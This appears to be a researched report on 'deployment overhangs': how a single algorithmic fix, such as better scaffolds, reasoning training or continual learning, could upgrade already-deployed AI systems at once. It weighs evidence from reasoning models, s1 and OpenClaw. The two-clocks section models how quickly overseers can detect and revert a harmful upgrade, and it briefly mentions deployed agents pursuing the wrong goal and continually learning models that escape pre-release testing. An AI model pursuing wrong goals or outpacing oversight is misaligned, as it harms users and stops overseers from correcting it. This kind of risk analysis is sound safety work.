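# Deployment overhangs: when one algorithmic fix upgrades AI systems already in use everywhere

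## What a deployment overhang is

A deployment overhang exists when many people and firms already use AI and one change of method could make much of that AI more capable at once. This change, called an algorithmic fix, removes a limit on what existing AI systems can do and leaves the hardware as it was. The improvement would need no new customers, since it would arrive through the chat apps, office programs, coding tools and phones that people already have. The AI copies, accounts, products and devices already in use are together called the installed base.

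Suppose a developer's model serves a billion people through a chat app and thousands of firms through their own software. The model is good at jobs that take a few days but loses track of what it is doing on longer ones. On Monday, a research team at the company finds a fix that lets the same model, on the same chips, work unattended for weeks. The test results look good, and on Thursday the developer switches the fix on. Customers don't buy, install or sign anything. A bookkeeper's assistant that could reconcile one account on Wednesday can run the whole month-end close on Friday, and an assistant used for fraud improves by just as much.

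This has not happened in full, though parts of it are already commonplace. OpenAI reported having a billion users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from thousands of businesses that are all customers of a single developer.

Nobody has yet seen the jump in ability that a deployment overhang would involve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. It published its latest figures in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks of about one work week and that this length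 doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment. Going from one week to four takes two doublings, so if the trend holds, month-long tasks are about seven months away. In the scenario, the whole installed base makes that gain between Wednesday and Friday.

### Where a fix can go

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce these weights. In pre-training, they expose the model to enormous amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and needs much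 less computing. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or an action.

A product needs more than a model. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts a chat window, web access and content filters around several models. A model's scaffold is the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, defines the scaffold as every fixed part of an agent other than the weights, including the standing instructions and the code that passes the model's requests to its tools.

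These distinctions determine how quickly a fix can reach systems already in use. A better scaffold or inference method doesn't change the weights. A post-training fix produces new weights, which the developer swaps in for the old ones. A fix that works only with fresh pre-training takes months and many expensive chips, and it produces the next model instead of upgrading the current one. Progress is shifting toward the faster kinds of change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. Continual learning (lasting improvement from experience while in use), a leading candidate for the fix, might require several of these kinds of change.

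The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the part of the installed base that nobody can recall is fairly recent.

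### Three overhangs

Hardware overhang is the oldest of the three ideas. Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the forecasting group AI Impacts defines it in its entry *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI already exists by the time someone writes the software. Many powerful systems then soon follow the first, because the owners of the hardware can switch it to running them. If the software is written while the hardware to run it is still very expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

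The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary developed, describes the same state in terms of algorithms. It says a "computing overhang" arises when a new algorithm exploits existing computing power far better than the old one did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at one benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This single benchmark supports the claim that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, but it covers fifteen years, so it isn't evidence about whether they can do so overnight.

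In July 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones broadened the idea of an overhang from chips to money and the willingness to spend it. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), he wrote that an overhang is when people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody does realise, the result is much more capable than anyone expected. As evidence, he noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. These companies could already afford a project 100 times larger than GPT-3, and Jones expected to see such projects within months.

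He also listed what might slow them down. The chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a hundredfold scale-up by several companies could use up the supply, and Nvidia could hardly expand production in months. His overhang differs most from the one in the opening scenario in how it closes. Companies had to raise money, buy chips and train new models, and each step took time and was hard to hide, whereas a fix to models already in use requires none of these steps.

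The meaning of "capability overhang" changed within three years. In March 2023 the AI policy expert Jack Clark used the term for abilities of GPT-4 that nobody had found yet (quoted in Willison, 2023). At release, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, so they didn't know all the ways it could be misused either. By January 2026 OpenAI was using the term to mean something closer to under-use. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. As a rough measure of that gap, it reports that heavy users draw on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. A companion post, *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), compares what AI can do with the value people get from it, which is a different quantity because a person can use a tool heavily and gain little. This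 report uses "capability overhang" to mean under-use.

Deployment overhang has no settled definition. Anthropic uses the term for autonomy that models could handle but aren't given. Its evidence is that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were slowly handing over more of what the models could already do. METR had estimated that one of those models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs. The Orange Pill Wiki's *Deployment Overhang*, a weak source but a sign of how people use the term, also defines it as a lag between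 what AI can do and what users and institutions have learned to do with it.

Both of those are slow adoption, which is already called capability overhang. It is a gap between what AI can do today and what people do with it. Here, a deployment overhang means that AI is in wide use and one algorithmic fix could make much of it more capable at once. The gap is between what the installed AI can do today and what it could do after the fix.

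The other two overhangs contribute to a deployment overhang. A model that works for weeks uses far more inference than one that answers a question and stops, so a developer short of chips would have to ration the new ability, which would slow everything down. Spare hardware would remove the need to ration, and some of it could come from training. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that when a training run ends, the chips it used become free to run large numbers of copies. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and a developer may want those chips for its next training run.

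People who ignore most of what their AI can do today will probably ignore the new ability too, at least at first, so for them the fix only widens the capability overhang, the gap between what they have and what they use. But an agent that already runs inside a company, with passwords and standing permissions, gets the new ability with the update, without anyone having to change their habits. Clark's older meaning of capability overhang also matters, because a developer that does not know what its model can now do will have trouble deciding what to watch for.

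### Does the word mean anything?

In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman advises people to avoid the term or define it each time they use it. He reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considers this definition useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on the methods, and with arbitrarily good methods very little would be enough. His best candidate for a standard meaning is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter listed seven things they had used the term to mean, any of which can be true without the others. These included the chance that researchers have overlooked easy improvements, the chance that a small group far from the big laboratories makes a breakthrough, and the difference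 between the computing needed to build an AI and to run it.

The complaint applies fully to deployment overhang. A good enough fix would make any installed base an overhang, so it is trivially true that one fix "could" upgrade it. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post reasonably replied, about the hardware case, that what matters is the possibility that only one or a few easy-to-find insights separate today's methods from much better ones. This makes an overhang a claim that could be wrong, though the commenter admits the concept is fuzzy because nobody knows how long an undiscovered insight will take to find.

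For deployment the way out is to drop the single word and ask about three conditions, all of which the scenario needs:

1. A large installed base. Many people and firms must already use the AI in question, and for harm at scale some of them must have given it access to things that matter, such as code, money or messages.
2. A fix that works on that base. It has to improve the models people already use, on chips that already exist, and researchers have to be able to find it.
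3. A fast channel between them. Somebody must be able to deliver the fix to most of the base in hours or days, without a separate decision by each user.

Without an installed base, the fix is a laboratory result. If the fix needs a new kind of chip or months of pre-training, the world gets roughly the kind of warning period Jones described. If the channel is slow, because firms test every update before accepting it or devices update only when their owners act, the upgrade spreads like an ordinary product.

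Each condition makes the others more likely, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. For example, a company with a billion users usually runs the model on computers it controls, which gives it the channel, and it has the revenue to pay many researchers to look for the fix.

### Two clocks

Even with all three conditions in place, a sudden upgrade need not end badly. It could be the best thing that happened to its users all year. Whether there is time to stop it going wrong depends on a race between two sums, both counted from the moment the developer switches the fix on:

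spread time = time to deliver + time to take up + time to do harm

response time = time to detect + time to decide + time to revert

Delivery ends when the upgraded model is available to users. Uptake ends when enough users, or enough of their agents, are using the new ability. The last part of the spread time is how long that use takes to cause serious damage, whether through misuse, error or agents that pursue the wrong thing. The response time is how long it takes for somebody to notice that something is wrong and connect it to the upgrade, for somebody with authority to decide to act, and for engineers to restore the earlier version. Risk is high when the spread time is shorter than the response time.

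In an invented example, delivery takes one day, uptake ten and harm five, so the spread time is 16 days. Detection takes 12 days, the decision three and the reversal two, so the response time is 17 days and the developer is a day late. Halving the detection time cuts the response time to 11 days, which leaves five to spare. But that holds only for users who need ten days to change their habits. For agents already at work in companies, uptake takes almost no time, so the spread time is about six days and even the 11-day response is too slow. Each group of users therefore has its own spread time, and the average across groups can be longer than the response time even when the fastest group's is shorter.

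The terms can also overlap. A developer that gives the fix to a small group first lengthens delivery for everyone else, but starts detection while most deployed systems still run the old version. Tests before release can catch a problem before delivery or detection begins if they are good enough, though Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities they track "are getting harder to measure".

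The decision may be the hardest term to shorten, because it depends on evidence that the other terms have not yet produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of this problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A company deciding whether to withdraw a feature that a billion people have just started to enjoy faces the same choice with less time to make it.

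With open-weight models, the response sum is infinite. Once people have downloaded the improved weights, no developer can restore the earlier version on their machines, so the time to revert those copies is infinite.

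## Which fixes can upgrade systems already in use, and by how much

Whether a fix can upgrade AI systems already in use depends on what it has to change, and so do its cost and the number of people who can apply it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made training far more efficient, but developers couldn't fit it into older networks and had to train new models from scratch. Asking a model to work "step by step" did help models that were already out, and the only drawback was a longer answer.

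| What changes | Works on installed models? | Cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or prompt | Yes, at once | Little or no training, but sometimes about 100 times more computation per answer | Anyone who can use the model |
| Computation per answer | Yes, if the model can make good use of it | No training, but every answer costs more | Whoever runs the model, and customers who can set its effort |
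| Weights, by a light fine-tune | Yes, as a new set of weights | From tens of dollars to about 1% of the original training | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Weights, by heavy retraining | Yes, after days or weeks | Hundreds of thousands of dollars and up | The developer, or a well-funded group if the weights are open |
| Architecture | Usually not | New pre-training, so millions of dollars and up | Companies that can afford pre-training |

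Architecture is the layout of the network, such as how information passes between its layers. Weights only work in the layout they were trained in, so a new layout usually means training from scratch. A light fine-tune and heavy retraining differ in how much training they take. Some fixes belong in several rows. Reasoning models combine heavy retraining with more computation per answer, and continual learning might also need a new scaffold.

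Far more people can invent a better scaffold than a better architecture. But a customer who builds a better scaffold upgrades only their own copy of the AI, and the improvement reaches everybody else only if the developer adopts it or other customers install it. The fixes that are easiest to install can also need the most computing power to run, in which case a shortage of chips would limit their use.

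### Compute-equivalent gain

A fix that adds ten points on a maths test is hard to compare with one that adds ten points on a trivia test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains into a common unit, training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once the fix is applied, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the fix would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

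Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute scores 40% on a test, and each tripling of compute adds ten points. A fix raises the score to 60%. Without the fix, reaching that score would have taken two triplings, or 900 units, so the compute-equivalent gain is 9. If a tripling adds only five points on a second test, the same 20-point rise there would take four triplings, a gain of 81.

A very large figure can therefore mean that the fix is excellent or just that extra training does little for that test. For example, Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, an early method for training models on human preferences, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests.

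Their survey covers what they call post-training enhancements, meaning any technique that improves a model after its main training. They sort these into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples
- scaffolding, such as splitting a job among several copies of the model
- solution choice, which means producing many answers and picking the best
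- data, which means making better examples for fine-tuning

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey estimates that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and some techniques cost less than a hundredth of that.

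Toolformer trained a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, with about 0.1% of the compute used for its original training. The model then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates, and its answers took no more compute than before. Other techniques require extra compute when the model is used rather than during training. Having a second model grade 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took 200 times as much compute.

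Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results and ran no experiments. They could often calculate only a lower limit, and they have little confidence in any single number. They also could not say how much the techniques would help when combined. They conclude that a developer judging whether a model is safe should leave a "safety buffer" for capabilities that later enhancements might add.

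The models in that survey are very old, but scaffolds still produce large gains on recent ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong AI models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests covered theory of mind, the ability to work out what the people in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, and revised it after looking at the mistakes. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% without changing its weights.

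The gain came mostly from ordinary code that took over steps the model did unreliably, from sorting questions by type, and from forcing answers into the right format. It does not mean that GPT-5.4-mini became nearly twice as good at understanding people. On one of the four tests, the best scaffolds used fixed rules that could produce the answers. A scaffold like this could greatly improve one company's invoice processing, where the jobs are all alike, but it would do little for a general assistant that gets many kinds of questions. Still, AI models wrote these fixes without a training run, so people may not be the bottleneck in producing them.

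### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the closest thing so far to the fix in the scenario. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, often checking their work and starting again when something looks wrong. Prompts could already produce short chains, but the new step was training models to produce long, useful ones by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts.

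OpenAI released the first of these models, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the full o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI kept most of the method secret and hid the model's chains of reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

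The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a model it had already built, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems with answers that a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

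advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring formatting, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is then 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group because every attempt has the same reward.

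DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, its answers grew longer, it began to recheck its work, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek put the final model, R1, through further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the then-current version of o1, though o1 stayed ahead on PhD-level science questions.

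DeepSeek estimates that the reasoning upgrade to V3 cost $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. This excludes the cost of building V3 and of some earlier experiments on a smaller model. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), so the upgrade used about 5% as much computing as that run. The upgrade's two main training runs took less than 12 days in total on 512 chips.

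Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. The research group fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of ordinary GPT models and read off where o1 would fall. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. About half of the Claude gain seems to come from the training and half from longer answers, which were 10 to 20 times as long when the model used extended reasoning.

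These figures depend on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and Epoch AI calls them highly uncertain. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI's testers did not prefer the o1 preview on some writing tasks. The method works best where a program can check the answer, so an upgrade of this kind would help programmers much more than novelists, even though it would reach both groups' assistants on the same day.

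Other developers soon used the same ingredients. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) finds them in DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron, which come from companies in China, France and the United States.

### Upgrading an open model for under $50

In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest recipe that would work. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They collected 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning on each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well made. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

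They then added a way to control how much computation the model used per answer. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait". The model kept reasoning and often caught a mistake. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the "Wait" and finds three.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
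|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, fine-tune only | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, fine-tune and control of reasoning length | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tune on DeepSeek-R1's output | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The AIME test has only 30 questions, so the s1 rows mean that the model went from eight right answers to 15 with the fine-tune, and then to 17 with "Wait" added. That is still a large change for half an hour of training. The gain from "Wait" levelled off after about six uses, and the model could start repeating itself.

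Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* reports that training s1 cost under $50 in cloud computing, but notes that s1 learned from Gemini's answers. So $50 is the price of copying the upgrade once a better model exists, and is little guide to the price of discovering it.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples were enough because the model had already been trained on huge amounts of reasoning in pre-training, so the fine-tune only activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same experiment, so it isn't independent support. If they are right, the first model in the table was under-elicited, meaning that its usual way of answering hid part of what it could do. Anyone who had downloaded it could have nearly doubled its maths score, but had no way of knowing this until someone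 found the recipe.

Light fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the team's collection scored only 36.7% on the AIME, so the selection mattered a good deal. A light fine-tune can also make a model better at what its makers measure but worse at something its users need. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on problems with whole-number answers, taken from an updated version of the s1 data, improved results on similar problems but lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The original s1 improved on both, so the loss isn't inevitable.

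Size was also an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably could not apply the new training to its largest model in time. A bigger model takes longer to run through practice problems, which makes every experiment more expensive. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and seems to have put its effort into a smaller model, which became GPT-5. A new training method might likewise reach the most capable installed models last, though a new scaffold would not face this delay.

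### OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows how a scaffold can spread without anyone pushing it out to users. It is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes how it keeps running in the background, activates itself at regular intervals, reads files, sends emails, runs commands and operates the browser, even while its owner sleeps. A language model provides the intelligence, while OpenClaw gives it access to the computer and keeps it running.

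The programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, and few people noticed it for about two months. *Agents Unleashed* traces its surge in popularity to a post on the tech-news site Hacker News in late January 2026. UNU reports that the project at one point gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), which calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

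The star and fork counts show that one person can build a scaffold that hundreds of thousands of people find interesting. They don't count users, because a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, and they don't measure how much more a model can do inside OpenClaw than in a chat window. The code can also change quickly after it is first built. GitHub lists more than 80,000 recorded changes in about nine months, or nearly 300 a day.

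Each of those people still had to find OpenClaw, install it and give it access to their accounts, so this was fast adoption of a new product, not an upgrade to one they already had. A large company can adopt the design and distribute it widely. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report, says that Meta launched a similar agent on 8 September 2026 and that the head of its AI lab confirmed OpenClaw had heavily inspired it. But people still had to choose to use that new product. The scenario requires a developer to put a scaffold like this behind an assistant that people already use.

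OpenClaw's maintainers also drew complaints when they put safety limits on what the agent could reach on a user's machine, but loosening those limits risked security incidents. A scaffold gets much of its power from access, which also increases the damage its mistakes can do.

### Do the biggest gains need the biggest computers?

A sudden upgrade to existing models is less likely if the largest improvements only show up in very large training runs. To study this, Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided past advances into those that help at any size and those that do little or even hurt in a small model and help only in a large one. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory, which hardly mattered when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became very valuable as models grew.

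The team tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three of the advances that help at any size gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson uses the literature to estimate the gains that depend on scale at 10 to 50 or more, with the transformer's by far the largest. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes a similar result. When the researchers extrapolate to the largest models of 2025, two changes account for 91% of all efficiency gains: the move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

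Both changes require new pre-training, so another improvement like them would arrive as a new model rather than as an upgrade to systems already in use. This is the best evidence that the scenario is unlikely, but it is weaker because the study, as Josephson says, left out everything developers do after pre-training or at the time of use. Reasoning models gained their factor of ten from those techniques.

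How much a fix applied after pre-training helps can also depend on the model's size. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only once a model is big enough, and that step-by-step prompting usually helps bigger models more. If a new fix behaves the same way, a researcher who tests it on a small model will underestimate its effect on the large one that a billion people use. Scaffolds may instead help weaker models more. Qian and colleagues found that the weaker of their two models gained more, as expected when code replaces steps that a stronger model already gets right.

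Scale also affects who gets an improvement first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this with two functions. Money i buys an amount of computing f_h(i), which depends on chip prices. Algorithms turn that computing into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better algorithms raise f_a. This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, which helps those with large budgets as well (the performance effect).

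Suppose $1 million trains a model to level 3, and each further level costs ten times more, so $100 million reaches level 5. Then someone makes training ten times more efficient. Level 5 now costs $10 million, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that a company with $1 million can now reach level 4 and one with $100 million can reach level 6, so the smaller company is still two levels behind.

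Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous ability first and that others will follow. They also argue that publishing a model's weights permanently removes the cost barrier for everyone. Reasoning models fit this pattern fairly well. OpenAI released one first, DeepSeek followed four months later, and s1 cost almost nothing because Qwen's weights and Gemini's answers were available. The gap between the leader and the followers is the time available to prepare defences, and it was short for reasoning models.

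It may be getting shorter. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every two months. If chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $2 million in a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three older estimates, which all have the compute needed falling by a factor of around three or four a year. That would leave the cost at $25 million or more. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level that somebody has already reached, and followers can copy what worked.

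### Jumps and smooth progress

These rates also give a way to judge whether reasoning models were a jump. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 equals about two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year, but only about seven months at MIRI's rate. AI Impacts used a similar measure when it searched 37 historical technology trends for sudden breaks. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each contributed more than a century of progress at the previous pace. Reasoning models, at two years or less, contributed far less. Very large jumps do happen, but AI Impacts looked partly where people already suspected them, so its sample can't show how likely they are for a typical technology.

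The gains also came in stages. Step-by-step prompting was in common use well before o1. The o1 preview scored 45% on the AIME, roughly halfway between GPT-4o and the full version, and OpenAI found that performance rose smoothly with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Most of R1-Zero's improvement was also gradual, but its accuracy jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. The shorter limit had kept the model from using some of the skill it had already learned.

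Progress that is gradual in the laboratory can still be sudden for users, who see only the versions that a developer releases. DeepSeek took less than two weeks of computing to go from V3-Base to R1. If it had swapped R1 into a billion people's assistants on the last day, those people would have experienced a jump, however steady the training had been. A developer creates the same kind of jump by withholding a fix until it works perfectly. OpenAI instead chose to release o1 when it was only partly finished.

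Another reason to doubt that the next fix will be as large is that developers may have already made the cheapest gains. According to Epoch AI, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything afterwards. Developers could therefore increase reinforcement learning tenfold with little effect on their total spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they do so every four months. At that pace, a hundredfold gap would close in eight months, and scaling reinforcement learning further would then require scaling up most of the training budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this growth could not continue for much more than a year.

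That year has passed, and the length of task that AI can finish in METR's tests is still growing fast. Either reinforcement learning could improve models more than the arithmetic suggested, or bigger budgets and other improvements have compensated. The argument also applies only to the method developers have been scaling, so it doesn't show how much a method nobody has tried at scale would add to the same models.

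## Continual learning as the leading candidate

Today's language models have two kinds of memory. The weights hold what a model learned in training, and the context window holds the text of the current session, including any documents the user has pasted in. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a window of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) holds as much as a 300-page book, and the model can find any detail in it. When the session ends, the window empties and the weights are unchanged. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

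Continual learning would let what happens in a session improve the model permanently. It is the leading candidate for the algorithmic fix because nearly all deployed language models lack this ability, and because people get good at most jobs by doing them.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on each day's sessions. But a network stores everything in the same weights, so learning something new tends to overwrite something old. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that it may be worse in larger language models. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material with the new, but so far they do this in occasional large updates, not while the model is in use.

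### Notes instead of learning

For now, developers give a model new information by adding text to its context window, which leaves its weights unchanged. A coding agent reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Retrieval software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context window. Chat apps summarise old conversations into a profile of the user and add it to the start of the next one. When a long job fills the window, the agent compresses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens and continues from there.

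The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that notes aren't enough. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel had seen a similar problem with Claude Code, which would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

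The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words and weaker for jobs already done through text. Patel makes a partial exception for software engineering, where notes work better.

### Patel's argument

Patel's June 2025 essay goes from this limit to a very large effect in five steps:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. Models can't do this, so firms can't use them as real employees.
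2. Once models can learn on the job, copies of them will work throughout the economy.
3. Each copy learns from the job it is doing.
4. The developer can combine what all the copies have learned, which no firm can do with its human staff.
5. The shared model is then learning every job at once. It might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without any further algorithmic progress.

A hypothetical example shows why the fourth step matters so much. If 100,000 copies each work for one day, together they gain 100,000 days of experience, or about 400 working years. Even if 99% of that experience repeats what other copies have learned, about four years' worth is left. Without the fourth step, each copy would gain only its own day of experience.

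In this report's opening scenario, the installed base improves once, on a Thursday. If Patel is right, it would keep improving after that, and a larger installed base would improve faster because it supplies more experience. A test on Wednesday would then measure the model before it had learned anything from that experience.

Patel did not expect it soon. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also expected a "broken early version" to come first and give plenty of warning.

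In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel described the possible effects of continual learning in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The developer might update its main model every day from millions of work sessions. There would then be no distinct point between training and release at which to test the model, so Patel suggests that any government checks be monthly or quarterly inspections. Customers would find it hard to switch AIs, because doing so would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. He also expects models to become less alike as they learn from different work.

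His prediction about release dates is the most directly relevant to safety. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from use, the company would have missed four months of learning from customers, and a rival with a weaker model could have released early and caught up. Developers would therefore have a reason to test for less time, when their tests were also becoming less informative.

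### Titans

Two designs from Google researchers show how a model might change its weights while in use. The first, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, adds a small memory network to a larger model. The larger model's weights stay fixed during use, but the memory's weights change as text comes in, and they change most when the text is surprising:

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

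M stands for the memory's weights, x for the latest input and ℓ for the memory's error on that input. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the error changes with the weights, so subtracting it reduces the error. θ sets how strongly the new input counts, and η sets how much surprise carries over from earlier inputs. Another term, omitted here, gradually removes old information.

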